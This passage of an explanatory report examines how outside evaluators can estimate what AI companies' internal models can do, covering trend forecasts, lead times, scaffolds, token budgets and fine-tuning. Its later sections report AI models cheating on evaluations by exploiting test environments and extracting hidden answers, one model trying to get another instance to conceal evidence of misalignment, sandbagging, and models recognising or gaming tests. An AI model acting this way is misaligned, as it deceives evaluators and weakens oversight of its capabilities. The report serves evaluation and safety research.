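The third difficulty is that the tasks were becoming too easy. In November, METR estimated how long a time horizon its old suite could measure by imagining an agent that matched the best existing agent's performance on each task. This composite scored about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without a few faulty tasks. METR considered the figure biased upward for any real agent, but a conservative estimate of what the suite could measure. Both values were below the 20-hour ceiling, so the suite might not have shown clearly whether a model had crossed it. METR had begun building longer tasks in autumn 2025, but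 in May 2026 it still described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

The projection therefore forecast the leading models poorly, while the 20-hour ceiling may or may not have held. METR's conclusion about harm is a separate question, because a longer time horizon on software tasks does not by itself enable an agent to survive a serious effort to shut it down. Outsiders estimating capability should not treat even the fastest past trend as an upper limit.

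### Forecasting benchmark scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compared six methods for forecasting benchmark scores. All six start with either a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it. Two predict the benchmark score directly from that. The other four first estimate the model's general ability and then predict the score from it.

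They measured general ability in two ways. One was an Elo rating, as in chess, from a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, a single number that summarises how well a model does across many benchmarks. General ability rises roughly in a straight line over time. The score on a single benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then flattening as it approaches 100%.

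To find out how well the methods work, Pimpale and colleagues pretended not to know the most recent results. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, used the oldest group to predict the second, the oldest two to predict the third, and so on. They did this for six benchmarks that mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and counted errors only for the best models of each period. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, in percentage points:

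| Measure of general ability | Starting from training computing | Starting from release date |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date worked better than the amount of computing used when combined with a measure of general ability. This helps outsiders, since most leading developers no longer publish how much computing they use. Pimpale and colleagues combined release date with Elo rating for their own forecasts because both are usually public.

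The error of 8 to 10 points, which would be good enough for many purposes, comes from an easy test. Some of the forecasts covered only two months, and few models were at the frontier in each period. The researchers say they have little evidence about longer forecasts. They also tested the methods on ordinary benchmarks and then applied them to agents, which must use tools and complete many steps.

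For agents, the way people use a model mattered more than the forecasting error. With a simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark. The best public scaffold raised this to 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore forecast two scores for January 2026, 54% with little effort to improve the agent and 87% with the best available techniques. For Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, the corresponding forecasts were 55% and 66%. They thought the gap was smaller for Cybench because people had put much less work into improving agents for it.

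The forecasts are much less precise about when models will reach a given level. With the best techniques, the central estimate for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, but the 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For equalling human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the central estimate was December 2026 and the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A range of nearly eight years would give an outsider very little help in judging whether an internal model has already crossed a threshold.

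Forecasts of this kind also depend on lead time, because they predict what the best public model will score on a given date, and an outsider has to guess when an internal model will be released. If a company releases its models about three months after staff begin using them, its internal model today should score about what the forecast predicts for the best public model three months from now. This works only if the company does release the model, and after its usual delay.

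### Breaks in the trend

The time horizon that METR measures has grown at a rate of 3.6 times a year over the whole series since 2019, but at 17 times a year since 2024. If the faster rate continues, a one-year projection from the long-term average will be too low by a factor of almost five. The faster rate may be a better guide because it is more recent, but it comes from fewer models and a shorter period.

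New methods can make forecasts based on earlier models too low. Pimpale and colleagues warned that theirs might be, because they had fitted nearly all of them to models that had improved mainly through more initial training. OpenAI's o1 had by then introduced another approach, in which a model learns to use extra computing to reason before it answers.

Progress could also slow down, for instance if developers can't keep increasing the computing power they use. A METR researcher has co-authored a paper on how much this would delay more autonomous AI. But when setting an upper limit on risk, an unexpected acceleration is more dangerous than a slowdown, which would only make the limit too cautious.

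An acceleration in AI progress is especially hard for outsiders to detect because it begins inside a company. If a company's researchers find a much better training method, their colleagues may use the resulting model for months before anyone else can test it. During that time, the public trend does not reflect the improvement. Projections from that trend are therefore least reliable when the internal model is unusually far ahead, which is also when outsiders most need an accurate estimate.

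Before accepting its projection, METR asked OpenAI whether the new model's abilities were consistent with the growth in effective compute. OpenAI said they were. Such an answer could reveal a break in the trend that public data does not show, if it is true and covers the company's newest models as well as the one under test. METR hopes developers will eventually share their development plans so that it can estimate the chance of a break instead of assuming there will not be one.

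### Estimating the lead time

The lead time may be the least certain number in the formula. METR chose 60 days before OpenAI had shared any information about it. OpenAI later gave METR confidential details, which METR said supported the 20-hour ceiling. Readers cannot check this because METR could not publish those details.

Anthropic had Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. These two periods are the clearest public evidence of how far ahead an internal model may be. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had been six weeks behind OpenAI's best internal model, that model's time horizon would have been about 3 hours 45 minutes, assuming the 89-day doubling time. A lead of 60 days would give about 4 hours 20 minutes, and a lead of six months about 11 hours. Since both periods come from real cases, an outsider without further information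 should consider the whole range.

Those periods may still understate the lead. They measure how long a company had a model before releasing or announcing it, but by then staff may already be using its successor. The lead also grows between releases. By May, a test from November is six months old, and an outsider who relies on it has to add those six months to whatever lead the company had in November.

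Testers may not even know which version to measure the lead from. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another three days later. On 11 November it learned that the newer one was final, and the next day it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally repeat the tests. This happened even though OpenAI was cooperating and the versions were only days apart. An outsider who has only the public model cannot tell whether the company's staff are using that version, a slightly later one or a different model.

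Outsiders can narrow the range by asking when staff first used the company's most capable model and whether a more capable one is in training. The date of first use would replace a guess about t with a known number, but only until staff move to the next model. The date does not help estimate d, so a company whose progress has suddenly accelerated could answer truthfully and still have a model far above the projection.

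## What a different configuration adds to capability

Even if a company's staff use the same model that an outsider tested, they may get much more out of it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do when people use it well. A developer can go beyond the tested configuration by removing safeguards, training the model further on particular tasks, giving it a better scaffold and more tools, or letting it use more computing power. The effects vary widely. In 2026, a change of scaffold raised one model's score on a set of unfamiliar games from 63% to almost 100%, while nearly doubling the inference budget on a software benchmark added less than one point.

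*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as prompting, tool use and scaffolding. Most of them improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. These figures are for models that are now several generations old.

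### Testing without safeguards

A public chatbot that refuses to break into a practice server scores zero on that test, even if it is able to do it. Evaluators therefore ask for a helpful-only variant, and ask the developer to switch off the filters that block requests and answers. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on external access, describe this as a way to estimate both the upper limit of a dangerous ability and how much protection the filters give. Usage caps on the commercial product can also leave an evaluator with too few runs.

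Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several checkpoints of Mythos Preview and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score among them. This is sensible because training a model to comply may also change its other abilities, and the helpful-only version will not always score best.

In Anthropic's virology trial, PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Six participants had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had the helpful-only Mythos Preview. In five more runs, the helpful-only model worked without a participant, in a scaffold with more tools.

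Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than the internet-only group. The model working in its scaffold averaged 4.0. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable, so the model fell well short of that threshold even without refusals. Its best protocol had two critical failures, as did the best one from the Opus 4.6 group.

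The groups were small, and the trial conditions may have affected the results as much as the model did. In an earlier trial, ten participants with the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group with its successor. They had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three.

No group used Mythos Preview with its safeguards on, so the trial does not measure how much help the safeguards block. It does help to bound the risk from both versions, since a model that fails with its safeguards off is unlikely to do better with them on. To measure the effect of safeguards, an evaluator would have to give the same test to the same model with and without them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would allow this, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners.

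### Fine-tuning for the worst case

A model that has stopped refusing may still have abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen kind of task, can reveal some of them. It can also add new skills, and an employee with access to the weights could use it to do so.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tested how well different techniques uncover a hidden ability. They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. They also used circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal processing behind an unwanted output, to make a version that was harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, better prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model. Steering, which directly alters a model's internal activity while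 it runs, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the circuit-broken models.

An evaluator who could only send prompts would have wrongly concluded that those models could not write the code. The researchers had hidden the ability on purpose, so their results do not show how often this happens in models that companies use. But they show that prompting can fail completely where fine-tuning succeeds, and that success on multiple-choice questions does not guarantee success on longer work.

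OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate a worst case before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are public, so testing only the original version would have been a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with a web browser, and separately on capture-the-flag exercises in a coding environment. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" threshold in both areas.

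The same reasoning applies to internal use, since a developer always has the weights of its own model. A low score after fine-tuning is much stronger evidence of safety than a low score from prompting, but another team with better data or more computing power might train the model to score higher. Outside evaluators can rarely run this test because they need permission to fine-tune the model, so they usually depend on the developer to run it and report the result.

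### Scaffolds and tools

The best recent measurement of what a scaffold can add comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. With it, the model writes notes to itself and chooses which ones to carry forward. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which shortens the older parts of a long conversation so that the model can keep working.

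The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same reasoning effort, the better harness added 36 to 80 points. An evaluator with only the Standard harness could have set reasoning effort to its maximum, seen 62.7%, and taken that score for the model's limit. At maximum effort, the better harness also cost less to run, about $17,000 instead of $26,000, so a cap on spending would not have kept the score down.

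Other tasks may show a much smaller effect. These games reward a player for remembering what it has already worked out, so a harness that preserves reasoning should help more here than on short, separate questions. ARC Prize also cautions that its games are tightly bounded and predictable, unlike the real world. In Anthropic's virology trial, the scaffold with more tools made little difference. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which introduces a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, describes earlier results on a similar set of conjectures, where neither a more elaborate agent nor an offline library of papers improved on a basic scaffold.

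An evaluator can try several scaffolds and report the best result for each kind of task, which gives a lower limit on what the model can do. As the previous section described, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly twice as high on SWE-bench Verified with the best public scaffold as with a simple one. An evaluator who tested only the simple scaffold would have missed this gain. The developer may have an even better scaffold, particularly if it designed the model and the scaffold to work together.

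### Inference budgets

A scaffold that lets an agent keep working is of little use if the evaluator stops it early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the effect of this limit in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow, with a simple scaffold, compaction and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

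For each benchmark they plotted the share of tasks solved against the number of tokens used. The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget and the largest one they tried:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
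| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets are already large. That explanation doesn't apply to HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the sample had only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

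Cyberattacks are among the tasks where a larger token budget helps most. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models had tended to get stuck early, but models from around November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which is a small expense for a company.

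The effect on the time horizon is larger than these percentages suggest. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, equivalent to about 13 months of progress at that pace. An outsider who carefully allows for the company's lead time could still be badly wrong if the test's token budget was too small.

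AISI still uses the small budget for some published estimates because, without it, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The budget makes models comparable, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do, so those estimates are not an upper limit on capability.

A small token budget limits agents most on long tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Agents needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. The relationship is loose, but evaluators can use it to check whether a test's budget was large enough. If the harm they are worried about would take a skilled attacker several days, an agent's failure with 2.5 million tokens is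 little evidence that it lacks the capability.

### More money on unsolved mathematics

FrontierMath Erdős shows the effect of spending much more on very hard problems. The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

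On the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while the other four models tested solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. Reaching all five cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, stresses in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that five is not a benchmark score, because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol.

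The budget explains only part of the difference between two and five solved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom also varied the agent setup and tried some problems more often than others. Astra solved two of the three additional problems in one of three attempts each, at $363 and $617. A single attempt at either would probably have failed, even with enough money.

A mistake in the benchmark run gives cleaner evidence about the effect of the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers used an older model's token prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. In one of them, Astra disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405, and the researchers left this result out of the official score. Within the same run, nearly doubling the budget raised the total from two problems to three. This comparison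 isn't perfect either, because the tool that told the model its remaining budget used the same low prices. When Astra had spent $300, the tool still showed about $140 available, and the model might have worked differently if the tool had shown its true spending.

Spending more still left most of the problems unsolved at the budgets anyone had tried. The researchers completed two to five attempts at each of 56 other problems, 172 attempts in all, and Astra solved none of them. But the five successes show that testing with a fixed budget understated the model's ability.

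According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the benchmark, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. This count includes solutions by any method, so it doesn't measure how much Astra would gain from a larger budget. But it does show that one model's score of 3% at $300 a problem was a poor guide to what would be possible two months later.

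### When to extend a budget curve

An outsider who cannot afford the company's budget may want to predict what the model would do with it. On AISI's cyber tasks, success rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. Over a range where this holds, an evaluator can extend the curve with a simple formula:

s(B) = s(B0) + g × log10(B/B0)

Here s is the success rate, B0 is the largest budget tested, B is the larger budget to predict for, and g is the gain in success rate for each tenfold increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues estimate g by dividing the gain from the last doubling before the limit by log10(2), or about 0.3. Suppose the coding agent's model solves 20% of a set of hacking exercises with 5 million tokens and 26% with 10 million. Then g is about 20 points, and the formula predicts 38% at 40 million tokens.

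Extending the curve by one or two doublings like this is reasonable if it is still rising steadily at the limit, the tasks cover a wide range of difficulty, and the checkpoint and scaffold stay the same. McFadyen and colleagues count growth of less than 1 point per tenfold increase as weak. By that standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's capture-the-flag exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. It also helps if the agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. On HealthBench, where agents had no such check, every model levelled off within the usual budget.

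Extending the curve much further is risky. Success cannot exceed 100%, so the curve must eventually flatten, and it may do so well below that level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for models from every release period it examines. It also finds that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs roughly 25 times as much inference computing to make up the difference.

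The formula can also predict far too little. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions and, by extrapolating, predicted none at 50 million either. Counting completed steps would have been more informative, because an agent can make measurable progress long before it finishes.

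The curve of performance against token budget for one checkpoint may not fit the next. In its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI found that performance on its ranges was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, and it expected further gains with more. McFadyen and colleagues later tested a newer checkpoint on The Last Ones, and its curve flattened before the limit, when it had already completed most of the steps. The newer checkpoint had less left to gain, so the flattening does not prove AISI's expectation wrong for the older one.

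A model's performance can plateau before the model reaches its limit because of a cap on the number of turns, a time-out, or a scaffold that loses track of earlier work. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how large the remaining gap can be. AISI is working on methods to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, but says it is still an open question whether this can be done reliably. Until such methods exist, evaluators are safer doing a few long runs on the hardest tasks than extrapolating from many short ones.

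### Whether worst-case results overstate ordinary use

Staff normally use a model differently from an evaluator who is looking for its limits. The company's coding agent may refuse some requests, stop after an hour and get one chance at each task. An estimate based on the best result from a helpful-only model, with a large budget and many attempts, could greatly overstate what this agent does in normal use.

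Some features of the tests support this objection. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right, but only 9 when it wasn't, and a user asking a real research question has no answer key to provide that feedback. Splitting the budget across ten separate attempts raised the HealthBench score from 50% to 78%, but the higher score counts any success among the ten, so a user would still have to recognise the good answer.

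For software work, though, much of this help is available in practice. A coding agent can run the company's test suite, and an attacker can see whether an exploit worked. On SWE-Bench Pro, counting only the first or last answer did not lower the score, because models that found a correct fix kept it. A small pilot also suggested that another model could often pick the best of several answers, which would recover much of the difference on some other benchmarks.

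Insiders also have good reasons to get the most out of their models. A developer that wants its agents to do more research will improve their memory, give them longer runs and fix the scaffold when they get stuck. It employs the engineers who built the model and has budgets that few outsiders can match. Epoch AI observes that the most impressive results in AI mathematics have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

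This incentive is strongest for work the company values. Its engineers work to make agents better at writing code and running experiments, and some of that skill carries over directly to breaking into computer systems. They have no comparable reason to make the everyday agent good at virology. For cyberattacks and AI research, an outsider should therefore expect normal internal use to come fairly close to the best measured results, and perhaps to exceed them. For biological weapons, the best measured results apply to a rarer case, in which an employee deliberately misuses a helpful-only model or fine-tunes one for the purpose.

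## When test results misstate what a model can do

An evaluator with the right model, a good scaffold and a large budget can still get a misleading score. The model may cheat, behave differently because it recognises the test, or fail on purpose. The test may also contain broken tasks, or tasks whose answers the model saw in training. Some of these problems make the score too high and others make it too low, so an outsider cannot correct for them all by adding a safety margin.

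| Problem | Effect on the estimate of ability | Check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Too high if cheated runs count as successes, possibly too low if they count as failures | Read the runs and score them both ways | Full records of each run, ideally with the model's reasoning |
| Evaluation awareness | Either way, depending on what the model does about it | Compare the model's reasoning in tests and in real use | Unedited reasoning and a sample of real use |
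| Sandbagging | Too low | Train the model on a correct example of the task, then test it again | Permission to fine-tune |
| Leaked answers | Too high | Write new tasks of the same difficulty and compare scores | An ordinary API |
| Faulty tasks | Usually too low | Look for broken tasks among failures and successes | Records of each run and the task files |

### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It normally scores such runs as failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that counting them as successes would by itself have added only about an hour to the time horizon. Seven months later, the same scoring choice changed the result for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by a factor of more than 20.

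OpenAI gave METR unusually good access for this evaluation, which METR (2026) published in June. Through an API, METR could use the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. It also told METR about incidents when the model had misbehaved during internal use.

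METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
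|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The lowest figure roughly matches that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Scoring cheated runs as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have completed the tasks honestly if it had tried. Excluding those runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheated runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and gives a result far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

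The cheating is also evidence about the risk of cyberattacks. A model that extracts hidden source code from a test environment has used some of the skills it would need to get around restrictions on a company's network. Scoring that run as zero may be fair when measuring software engineering, but it leaves out this evidence.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to reach this conclusion. Neither is a good substitute for METR's own measurement, especially since the trend had already underestimated the leading models that spring.

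Deep access was not enough for METR to produce a usable estimate. It had the model, its reasoning and a version without guardrails, but it had too few long tasks that the model would complete without cheating. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules and environments that are harder to exploit might have given a better estimate. Developing these takes time and skilled staff, and an evaluator could do much of the work without further access to the model.

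The access was more useful for judging how the model behaved. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents, the model had tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot show whether models are learning to evade monitoring. The question soon mattered in practice, as GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later. METR now proposes to study developers' internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse problems.

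OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. According to METR, the two had an informal understanding that the review was about confidentiality, and it did not change the conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, so METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Faulty and leaked tasks

When METR read failed runs by an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent lacked. Removing seven of these tasks raised the time horizons of both that model and GPT-5 by about 28%. The faulty tasks had made both models look weaker without affecting the comparison between them. Some broken tasks are therefore less of a problem for an outsider comparing an internal model with a reference model than for one who needs an absolute limit on the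 internal model's capability.

METR calls its correction highly biased because it investigated only failures. Broken tasks can also let bad work pass. In METR's SWE-bench study, for example, maintainers rejected many fixes that had passed the automated tests. An evaluator who checks only failed runs will miss these tasks, and each repair they make will raise the estimate.

Leaked answers are harder to detect because outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on. Outsiders can, however, write new tasks and keep them private. If a model does much worse on these than on equally difficult published tasks, it may have memorised some of the published answers. Sending private tasks through a developer's API reveals them to the developer, so evaluators need an agreement that the developer will not train on them. A benchmark of unsolved problems, such as FrontierMath Erdős, has no answers to leak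 at first, but once solutions are public, models trained later may have seen them.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines how it increased during a stage of o3's training that rewarded ability and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage of training did not include alignment tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research had reported this increase in a September 2025 paper.

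This kind of awareness stayed at zero on OpenAI's internal tests of difficult engineering work. But in both kinds of test, the model increasingly reasoned about how somebody might be grading or monitoring it, a broader habit that Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming. A model can do this without knowing whether it is in a test, and its guesses about the grading can be wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts work by OpenAI and Apollo in which models acted covertly more often when their reasoning about the test was suppressed, and less often when such reasoning was added. This suggests that a model can look safer in a test than it would be in use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites conflicting evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who added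 or removed such reasoning in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. A model can also look less safe in a test than it would be in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Apollo Research saw a correlation between GPT-5's awareness of tests and its honest behaviour, but later decided that this was not clear evidence that one caused the other. The difference between GPT-5 and its helpful-only version was much larger. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives their rates of covert actions across 24 test environments as 2.46% and 28.36%. An outsider who used the public model's behaviour to predict that of an internal helpful-only model would have underestimated the rate by a factor of more than 11, whether or not either model recognised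 the tests.

### Comparing tests with real use

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to make its tests look like real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares the institute's test scenarios with records of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This helps to separate two ways a model might recognize a test, from the task itself or from the environment around it. The institute can make the environment more realistic, but some tasks may always look suspicious. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that developers probably don't yet give to models.

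A developer can make a similar comparison with its customers' requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used another AI model to look for places where the Beam model said it was being tested. The Beam model said this about as often in safety tests as in ordinary use, except in jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to break its rules. The report warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often do this, according to a passage from its system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

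OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with its Codex coding agent, and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The final version of o3 metagamed in 58% of samples in one test with an impossible coding task. The first two rates suggest that models rarely write about oversight in everyday work, but comparing them with the third does not measure how much a test changes behaviour, because the rates come from different models and very different tasks.

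None of these comparisons shows whether a model's ability in a test matches its ability at work. An outsider could check this only by comparing the internal model's results on real tasks with its results on test tasks of similar difficulty, and only the developer has records of the real tasks.

### Reading the chain of thought

Evaluators can often learn why a model failed by reading its reasoning. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR used an AI system to review the model's chain of thought. The review found many cases of cheating, and METR said it helped determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, or sandbagging. METR found no sign of sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning either, and that model's scores matched both earlier expectations and other benchmarks. But METR described its evidence as weak and said it was less confident than it would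 like to be.

This check works best when a model has to think hard to mislead. In another experiment, METR gave models questions they could answer only by using clues. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had done so. In its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that each company's most capable model could not carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. A model that planned to fail convincingly over several hours of work would therefore probably leave traces of the plan, but it might decide to choose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question without leaving any.

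The model's written reasoning can also be hard to interpret. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it, and OpenAI's researchers noticed this only after extensive manual review. In one test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the late ability-focused stage of training and release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing these thoughts down. An outsider also has to trust the developer's statement that it did not train the model to make its reasoning look harmless.

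### An experiment in detecting sandbagging

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators can detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The UK AI Security Institute ran the experiment with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. A second team of three or four people received the models and their scores, and had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking exercises, expert science questions and noughts and crosses. For comparison, the second team also had a weaker model that it knew was honest.

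In the first phase, the evaluators had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% sure that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and the only model they judged fit for use was in fact sandbagging. One of the honest models was a copy of their own comparison model, padded to look larger. They expected more from a model of that apparent size, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

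The evaluators also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged the sandbagger that the team had trusted. But harmless quirks in other models also triggered them, and the team did not rely on the probes.

In the second phase, the evaluators had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on one correct solution to a test task sharply improved the scores of the sandbagger they had missed, and they identified it. They also cleared one honest model. But they became less sure about the other sandbagger, which they had flagged earlier, so they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to train this other sandbagger on the hacking exercises, the one test on which it was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues later found that training it on a single example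 would have raised its score on those exercises by 35 percentage points.

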